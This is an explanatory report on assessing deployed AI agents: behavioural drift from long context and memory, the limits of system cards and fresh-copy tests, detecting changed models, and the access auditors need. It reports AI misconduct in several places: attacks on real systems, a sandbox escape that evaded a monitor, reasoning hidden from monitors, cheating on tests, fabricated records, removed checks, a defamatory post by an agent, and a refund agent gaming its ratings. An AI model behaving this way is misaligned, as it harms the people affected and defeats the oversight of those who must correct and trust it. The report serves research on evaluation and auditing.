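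*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 long sessions of real work with the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, donated by volunteers. One session was 9,643 steps long. The researchers copied the context at various points, asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A model that says it has no preference after the filler may answer "Python" after a day's programming.

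A language model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they fitted the assistant's usual manner. After receiving the contents of one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after the filler. But several findings suggest that the particular history contributed little to this shift. The shift was present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. Text from an unrelated work session had a similar effect. Across 169 compactions, the score changed by an average of only 0.03 points, so compressing the history neither removed the shift nor made it worse.

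The size of the effect is also uncertain. Over all 57 sessions, the main grader found an average gap of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but graders from five model families disagreed on whether the shift was positive or negative. Newer models haven't all improved. In tests from September 2026, GPT-6 showed almost no drift, while Opus 5 had the largest gap of all at 1.20 points. A long history could even be useful for work. Models continuing the same task made more accurate tool calls, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the file names, error messages and code still in the context.

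Drift can also weaken a character that a deployer has asked for. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested three models over 100 turns with instructions to be sarcastic or cold. The sarcastic versions became milder and the cold ones warmer, each moving back towards its model's default. By the hundredth email of a session, the tone of the furniture shop's agent might depend more on the developer's training than on the shop's instructions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work with similar results. One proposed explanation it gives is that, as the conversation grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the text the model attends to.

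### The effect of stored memory

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how a growing memory changes an agent's behaviour. They gave AI office assistants a stream of harmless tasks, including about 4,000 interactions at an invented medical practice. After every 200 interactions, they saved a copy of the memory and tested an assistant using that copy on the same 40 requests. The tests did not change the memory. For comparison, an otherwise identical agent without memory answered the same requests.

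They counted a violation as memory-induced only if three conditions held. The answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something in the memory. If *U*(*x*, *ℓ*) is 1 when request *x* leads to such a violation after *ℓ* interactions, and 0 otherwise, the violation rate is the average over the test requests:

*q*(*ℓ*) = (1/40) Σₓ *U*(*x*, *ℓ*)

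The error rate generally rose as the memory grew. In the invented workplaces, it reached about 30% to 50% for memory systems that searched widely through old material. For a system that kept only recent exchanges, it stayed flat, often between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the interactions weakened the effect for some systems but didn't remove it, so the content of the memory mattered more than its order. The researchers had selected requests that caused trouble in a pilot run, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often such errors happen in normal use, although randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

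One of their examples resembles the customer's complaint. An assistant had processed two emails, one granting an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other granting a colleague £25,000. Its memory recorded the two amounts as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which nobody had authorised.

On real emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations increased for the agent with memory and the agent without it, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive. An assessor who tested only the agent with memory could easily have blamed the increase on its memory.

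Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw, free software for running an agent on one's own computer, and a similar platform called SecLaw. Each agent had a note from an earlier task that would lead it to expose passwords if it followed the note carelessly. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest increase and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw and reached 30% on SecLaw, but with only 20 test tasks, those rates represent just two and six failures.

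*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) studied agents that learn from their own experience. A programming agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder worked through three rounds of ordinary software tasks and wrote down strategies that had worked. Its refusal rate for requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% before the tasks to 54.4% with these strategies in its context, although its weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the rate to only 66.9%.

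In another of their experiments, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of simulated customers, and the researchers gave it the same ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Using the logs, the researchers traced the change to an unreasonable refund that the agent had granted between rounds 50 and 60, which earned it a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. This was a single simulation with an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, so the timing has no significance in itself. But the experiment shows how one event can change an agent that had behaved well until then, and why the shop's agent on day thirty might follow a different refund policy from the one its staff tested.

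These agents went wrong without anyone misleading them. *MemEvoBench* (2026) deliberately added misleading memories, faulty tool results and biased feedback. Safety fell substantially, and fixed warnings in the prompt were not enough to prevent it.

### Tools and procedures that agents write themselves

Some agents also write small programs, or tools, for one task and keep them for later. Shao and colleagues gave 25 pairs of tasks to agents built on eight models. The first task in each pair was harmless and might lead the agent to create a tool, and the second was similar but had a hidden security risk. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data and later used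 it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The experiment doesn't show how often an agent that began with the second task would have made the same mistakes, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of history than the memory tests.

Changes to an agent's procedure can have a similar effect. The researchers used an automatic method to search for a better way to organise an agent's work on programming problems. The resulting procedure was to produce three solutions and combine them. This seemingly harmless change reduced refusals of harmful requests from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favoured the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous. An assessor who had only the original scaffold would have tested a considerably safer system than the one in use.

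### Messages from other agents

An agent may also read text that other agents have written. There is less evidence on this than on context and memory. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent had a task with no honest solution, and it could find a message board where other agents had left notes on how to carry out the attack. None of the eight production models attacked in any run. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encourage cheating attacked in 38% of runs. Training clearly made a difference, but the effect of the notes is harder to judge because the published rates don't separate runs in which the agent read them from runs in which it didn't.

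Models can also influence each other by talking. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which an older model, Llama 2, conversed with itself and drifted significantly within eight rounds. In another study, instructions encouraging a group of models to debate unexpectedly made their assigned characters less stable. Such experiments mix the effect of other agents' messages with that of a longer context. Separating the two would require giving the model the same number of messages from a person.

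### A long-running agent outside the laboratory

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project requires a human to be responsible for new code. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then researched his past work and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. In a second post, it listed what it had learned, including the advice to "fight back". It later apologised and kept proposing changes to other projects.

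The posts look like the product of a rejection, a search for material and a lesson drawn from the dispute, but the public record could not show how much that history contributed. OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, which the agent can edit. Shambaugh did not know whether the owner or the agent had added the focus on open-source software to that file. He publicly asked the owner for the file and the name of the model, which he would have needed to begin separating the effects of the agent's instructions and training from those of its experience.

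The owner came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. He had rotated the agent between several AI models, so a replay would also need a record of which model was running when the agent wrote the post.

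## Why do published documents and tests of a fresh copy not settle the matter?

An investigator who cannot get the shop's records can still read what the companies have published about the model and the platform. She can also open her own account on the platform, set up an agent in the same way and test this fresh copy, meaning a new instance with an empty memory. Both can teach her a lot about the product. But the documents may describe an earlier version, the fresh copy may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, and neither contains any trace of the email from day eleven.

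### System cards as snapshots

A system card describes a model on one date, in the configurations that the developer tested. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and added a list of changes two days later, so any copy saved on the first day was already out of date. For example, the company corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 had performed best in one test, and noted that the earlier text had described the initial version of certain safeguards.

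Deployers then add prompts, tools and memory that the people who wrote the system card never saw, and even a short addition can greatly change how the model behaves. In November 2026, Anthropic published a test called Siren, in which agents do routine work inside a deliberately weak sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) with something useful just outside it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) gives the results for more than 1,700 scenarios. Recent Claude models looked or reached outside the sandbox 21% to 32% of the time, but only about 2% or less when the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules. A deployer who adds or deletes those few sentences can therefore change the rate about tenfold, and a reader of the system card would not know which sentences the furniture shop had written.

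Often there is little to read. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for more than half of the safety entries in their index of agents. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a group led by Stanford researchers, scores the companies that develop the models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, a year later, although the researchers had also changed some of their criteria. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. An investigator of a running system most needs the information about use and effects.

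### Changes after release

Providers also change the models, prompts and servers behind a product without changing its name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company had made several changes to the model's training, partly to make better use of user feedback and fresher data. Ezell and colleagues recount that each change had looked beneficial individually, and that OpenAI concluded the combination may have caused the problem. If OpenAI did not foresee the effect of its own update, someone relying on an older description of GPT-4o could not have foreseen it either.

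In the Grok incident of May 2025, described earlier, xAI changed the system prompt. The company said the new wording directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A copy of the weights from that day would have shown nothing unusual.

A system's behaviour can change even when its weights and prompt stay the same. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three faults in its serving infrastructure had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One sent some requests to servers configured for a different context length, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The faults overlapped and affected different users at different times, so one customer could reasonably report a sudden decline while another saw nothing wrong. Anthropic's own tests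 had not picked up the problem users were reporting.

### How outsiders can detect a changed model

Outsiders can detect some of these changes by putting the same questions to a service many times and comparing its answers with a reference sample. Suppose a researcher asked a model a multiple-choice question 200 times on the day of its release, and it chose answer A 140 times (70%). A month later she asks the same question 200 times, and it chooses A 110 times (55%). If nothing has changed, her best estimate of the common rate is 250 out of 400, or 62.5%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such samples varies by chance, is then

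√(0.625 × 0.375 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.048

The observed difference of 0.15 is about 3.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in only about one comparison in 500, so the researcher has good evidence that something has changed. With 40 samples each time, the same percentages would be weak evidence, because chance would produce such a difference in about one comparison in six. Smaller changes take more samples to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 67%, at the usual 5% threshold for false alarms, she would need about 3,750 samples on each occasion.

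Irena Gao and her co-authors extended this idea from single answers to whole texts in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They compare the two samples with a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy. If *x* and *x′* are two answers from the service, *y* and *y′* are two answers from the reference model, and *k* measures how similar two texts are, its square is

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

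where E stands for the average over many pairs. If the service runs the reference model, an answer from the service resembles a reference answer as much as it resembles another answer from the service, and the total is close to zero. It grows as the two sets of answers diverge. In the summer of 2024, Gao and her co-authors tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published.

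Such a difference can arise without the provider swapping the model. Different serving software can change a model's outputs even with the same weights and settings, and so can storing the weights at a lower numerical precision to save memory. *API-TAIL* (2026), a successor, therefore tests whether the answers fit any of a range of legitimate configurations. It computes how probable each answer is under the claimed model and counts the very improbable ones. A high temperature also produces unusual answers, so the method first estimates the temperature from the batch of answers it is checking. Another successor, the rank-based uniformity test, generates several answers to each question with the reference model and checks where the service's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Both newer methods need only one answer per question and can use ordinary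 questions, which presumably makes it harder for a provider to recognise the check and send it to a better model.

All three methods work best when the reference weights are public. The shop rents a closed model, so an outsider could compare the model's answers only with answers someone saved earlier. If nobody saved any on day eleven, there is now no way to test whether the model changed between then and day thirty.

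These tests can't show what a particular instance did, because every sample comes from a new conversation. The answers would be the same whether or not the shop's agent had promised the customer a refund. The researcher could instead send 200 emails to the shop's own agent, but they would enter its context and perhaps its memory file, altering the instance she wanted to examine.

### Rare behaviour in tests of a fresh copy

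Testing a fresh copy directly has a different weakness, which is that serious failures can be too rare to show up. When Anthropic first searched for cases in which Claude had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found six such runs. That is a rate of

*p* = 6/141,000 ≈ 0.0043%

or about one run in 23,500. If every run had the same independent chance of going wrong, the probability of seeing no such failure in a test of 1,000 runs would be

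(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

An assessor who ran 1,000 tests would have about a 96% chance of seeing no failures. She would need to run about 70,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

If 1,000 independent runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. This is not very reassuring for a busy deployment. If the shop's agent answers 100 emails a day, a failure rate just below that limit would mean about nine unauthorised promises in thirty days.

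But the 141,000 runs were neither independent nor alike. Four of the six failures came from the same exercise and hit the same company, and one outside partner had built all the exercises that went wrong. Anthropic's search also missed some transcripts, which were later found to include a seventh failure. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many from training or from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no further cases of similar severity. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and, in nine of 43 runs, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

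| Set of runs | Runs with failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search, about 141,000 transcripts | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search, about 481 million transcripts | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI's exercise with Mythos 5, 43 runs | 9 | 1 in 5 |

The sets cover different models and define failure somewhat differently, so the table can't show that one model is more dangerous than another, but it does show that a rate means little without a description of the runs behind it. At AISI's rate, 20 runs of the right exercise would be enough for a 99% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, whereas at the rate in the first search, 1,000 runs would probably miss it.

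Choosing the right situation to test therefore matters more than adding runs, but it is hard to do in advance. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a test that combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The person testing a fresh copy of the shop's agent has the same problem, because the mistake on day eleven might have required both a particular note in the memory file and a certain kind of angry email. Without the records, she would not know to try that combination.

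### Models that recognise tests

Even in the right situation, a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. There is a precedent in the car industry. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected the official laboratory test from signs such as steering wheel position. The cars ran their full pollution controls only during the test, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed this. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by attaching instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

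Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, and an expert could find it in the code. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The review *where we are on evaluation awareness* gives one likely cause, which is that developers train models on material that resembles the tests. Over the later stages of its training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning that it might be in a test in 20% of one set of artificial scenarios to mentioning it in 80%. Anthropic found that these scenarios closely resembled ones it had used in training.

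In some tests, newer models very often show awareness of being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on the UK institute's tests of models before release. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In 96% of the runs of a single test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. A model can consider the possibility of being evaluated without believing it. Still, it is clearly difficult to design a test that such a model would mistake for ordinary work.

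A model's awareness that it is being tested matters to an assessor only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic has tried to measure this by examining the model's internal activity during audits and having another model judge whether the audited model's belief that it was in a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the audit's results.

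A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), two versions of Claude Fable worked on a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. When the prompt stated that the environment was a benchmark for measuring agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and this comparison used one environment. Still, an assessor who had concluded from Fable 5.1 that such statements don't matter would have been wrong about Fable 5.2.

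Models behaved worse in a test than in real use in an OpenAI study of 3 November 2026 by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). People usually worry about the opposite, that models behave better under observation, as Volkswagen's cars did. The study compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

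The models' guesses about the purpose of the test could explain much of the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text, it succeeded in only 22.8%, probably because it took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen matched tests with real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample. But their result means that an assessor can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is somewhat worse than the test score, because it may also be better.

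Recognising when a model knows it is being tested is also becoming harder, because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. AISI measured this by having models solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier models managed only problems that would take about six. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave topics out unprompted. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching.

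AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox without setting off a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the total. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these figures, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

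People can disagree about what good test results mean. After AISI's incident with Mythos 5, newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

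### Tests built from real usage

Developers can build tests from records of real use, much as the West Virginia University researchers took their instruments onto the road. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and can later compare that forecast with the actual rate.

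They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave and cover only forbidden content, such as sexual material. For the kinds of forbidden content whose real frequency changed by at least half, the new method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests. Across all kinds of misbehaviour with changes of that size, the new method was right 84% of the time. Its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Under the new method, the models also showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use.

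The method was less impressive when compared with simply assuming that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, its forecast was more accurate than the previous rate in only 11 of the 20 categories, and it was no better on average. This is partly because many rates had stayed about the same. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, the method's forecast was more accurate in eight.

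Williams and colleagues' worst forecast concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its search tool as a calculator. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 redo replies in conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and the kind of conversation now matched real use, any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment, including its imitation tools. The environment was the main source of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

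Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to publication. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models continue about 100,000 of them. For three recent models, the resulting misalignment rates were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average, which is surprisingly close for data two to three years old. Outsiders would not need the chain of thought for most categories of misalignment. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 across all five models.

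The errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of failure most closely connected with agents, such as misreporting completed work, than for the rest. Most conversations in WildChat are short and involve no tools, so they offer few opportunities for such failures. OpenAI's private sample has a related gap, since it leaves out business accounts, programming sessions and everything sent through the developer interface, which is how the shop's platform uses the model. Each test also covers a single reply, so it would not show how an agent changes over thirty days.

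Even when a test uses real tasks, the model may not take it for real work. To test agents, OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools' responses, based on recorded ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistencies in the imitated responses can give the test away, and that an environment which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The method therefore needs continual checking against real use, which outsiders can't do unless a developer gives them the figures.

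### Uses of documents and fresh copies

An investigator should still read the documents first. They show which model a company was offering on a given date and what the developer knew and claimed about it. They can also help the investigator decide what to look for in the records. For example, Anthropic's earlier system cards described milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning, the two faults the company later found in the cybersecurity incidents. A reader of those cards would have known to check whether the model was interpreting evidence in its own favor.

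Testing fresh copies is the best way to find out what a system can do. If an agent with the shop's tools manages even once to pay a refund above the limit, the limit does not work, even if the failure is rare and whether or not the agent believed it was being tested. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the system can't do something, because the model may not have used its full ability. OpenAI uses AI agents as auditors, which keep changing the task until a model misbehaves. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost ones. This method can find failures that random testing would miss, but it can't show how often they happen in ordinary use.

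Tests are also useful for comparing models, even when the absolute figures are wrong. All of OpenAI's models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, but the models that scored better in the test tended to do better in real use too. A shop choosing between two models, or between two wordings of its system prompt, can therefore get some idea of which will do better by running the same cases on both.

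In the customer's case, the investigator could send 1,000 invented complaints to fresh copies with the shop's system prompt. If the copies promised forbidden refunds in response to 50 of them, the shop would have a fault to fix, and the customer's story would be more plausible. If the copies promised none, her story would be less plausible, but an agent with eleven days of other people's emails in its memory might still have made the promise.

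## What access do outside assessors need?

So far, the investigator of the furniture shop's agent has had only published documents and her own account on the platform. To find out more, she must ask the shop, the platform company or the model developer for something they normally keep private. What she should ask for depends on her question. For example, a transcript would show what the agent wrote on day eleven, but not how often other agents make the same promise.

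### Four types of access to a model

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added their own term, outside-the-box access.

An assessor with black-box access chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, as any customer can. She can run standard tests and try to provoke harmful answers, but she can't examine the parts of the system separately. If the shop's agent fails to pay a 300-euro refund, she can't tell whether the model rejected the refund or the scaffold blocked the payment. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

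Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. In the earlier refund example, the agent refused outright 1.9% of the time. An assessor who saw only outputs would need 0.019 × 0.981 × (1.96/0.005)² ≈ 2,900 samples to measure that rate to within half a percentage point. With grey-box access, she could read the probability after one query if the choice depended on a single token.

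White-box access includes the weights, the activations and the gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output. Gradients make it much faster to search for inputs that cause failures. Suppose the assessor wants a wording that makes the model approve a forbidden refund. Let *L* be a number that falls as approval becomes more likely, and let *e*(*v*) be the list of numbers that represents token *v* inside the model. Replacing the token *xᵢ* at position *i* with *v* changes *L* by about

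Δ*L* ≈ (*e*(*v*) − *e*(*xᵢ*)) · *gᵢ*

where *gᵢ* is the gradient of *L* at that position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token request has about a million possible single-token replacements. One pass forwards and backwards through the model gives all 20 gradients, from which the assessor can estimate the effect of every replacement and then test only the most promising. With black-box access, she would have to send a separate query for each.

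White-box access also lets an assessor fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. If a small amount of training brings out a dangerous ability, the model already had it and ordinary questions failed to reveal it. Casper and colleagues describe a variant, de facto white-box access, in which the assessor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but can't copy the weights.

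Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built the system and how it is being used, such as source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. The amount can vary greatly, and a published model card provides only a little. This information can't replace access to the model, but it helps an assessor to decide what to test and to trace faults to the decisions that caused them.

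As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models had worked with black-box access and documents such as model cards. Casper and colleagues concluded that audits should always state what access the auditors had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results.

### What a running system adds

The four types of access were designed for assessing models. Outside-the-box access comes closest to what the customer's case requires because it includes deployment details, but Casper and colleagues do not list the records of individual runs.

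The investigator would first need transcripts from more than the two days in dispute, so that she could see how the agent normally handled refunds. Under a September 2026 agreement with Anthropic, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems, and it may read transcripts from outside the periods of those incidents. The agreement was useful even before the investigation began, because Anthropic found the transcripts of the fourth incident while gathering material for METR.

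To rerun the agent from a chosen moment, the investigator would need its context, memory file and tool state from that moment. She would also need the exact model version, since Anthropic's replays showed that newer models can respond differently to the same history. Outsiders may be unable to get that version on their own. The fourth incident, for example, involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 that the public could not use.

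The deployment configuration includes the system prompt, the tools and their permissions, the scaffold version, the sampling settings and the safeguards. In Anthropic's incidents, the models ran without its products' usual cybersecurity safeguards. The company found that the filters in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. An outsider who tried to reproduce them with the public product might have concluded that they could not happen.

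Finally, the assessor would need to speak to staff. Employees know which logs exist, who edited the prompt on day nine and whether anybody noticed a problem. Anthropic's agreement allows its employees to share confidential information with METR. Employees are presumably more candid without their manager present, and in October METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

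The least access that can answer a question varies a great deal:

| Question | Least access that can answer it | Access that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Did this instance do X? | Authentic transcripts or tool logs for the relevant time, or outside traces such as sent emails | Weights, source code or tests of a fresh copy |
| Would it do X again? | The exact model version, with the saved context, memory, tools and settings, and permission to run it many times | The transcript alone, which shows one outcome |
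| Is X common? | A random sample of transcripts from many instances, or the ability to search all of them and count | The records of one instance |
| Why did it do X? | The transcript with its full chain of thought, and the ability to edit it and rerun the exact model; for causes in training, also training records and model internals | The model's own explanation |

The customer's complaint requires the least access, and questions about causes require the most. Even full access may not be enough to answer questions about causes. Anthropic could examine its training data and the transcripts of training runs, but it did not find a definitive root cause for the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident. It found examples of such reasoning during training, but they did not become more common as training went on.

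METR published a proposal on this subject in July 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, it covers the questions an outside investigation of a misbehaving agent should answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share their findings.

### AI Assurance Levels

Assessors also need a way to tell readers how much confidence their access justifies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of the leading developers.

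AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company, including those from models that only its staff use. At AAL-3, they leave fewer assumptions unchecked. At AAL-4, verification is continuous, and the auditors can rule out any materially significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically and organisationally feasible.

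Outside assessors should get more access at higher levels of assessment. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding should therefore state the conditions under which it is valid and expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

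This rule would be hard to apply to an agent with a memory. Suppose an auditor finds that the shop's agent promises only refunds that the shop's policy allows. If the finding is valid only for the memory file she tested, it expires as soon as the agent saves another note. A finding that the scaffold blocks payments above 200 euros would last much longer, because it depends only on code that changes occasionally. Auditors of running systems may therefore do better to look for limits that hold no matter what the agent has learned.

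The levels also measure confidence in claims about a company rather than establish what happened in one case, so a developer could pass an AAL-2 audit without anyone looking at the customer's emails.

In October 2026, Anthropic introduced a scheme that ranks assessors by their access and right to publish. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. The middle tier gives assessors more information and lets them publish without approval, although Anthropic can demand certain redactions. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's, and METR is the only organisation in it.

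### What METR has received in practice

METR's work gives the best public picture of how much access developers will grant. It reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model that could contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, an internal critique of it, sample data from alignment tests, and written and spoken answers from key employees. METR also had Anthropic complete a checklist of the assumptions behind its argument, and asked whether any employee had reported concerns about the report as a whistleblower.

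METR agreed that the risk was low. Its comments also changed the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. But METR checked Anthropic's argument largely with material Anthropic supplied. If Anthropic had wanted to mislead METR, METR probably could not have found out with this access.

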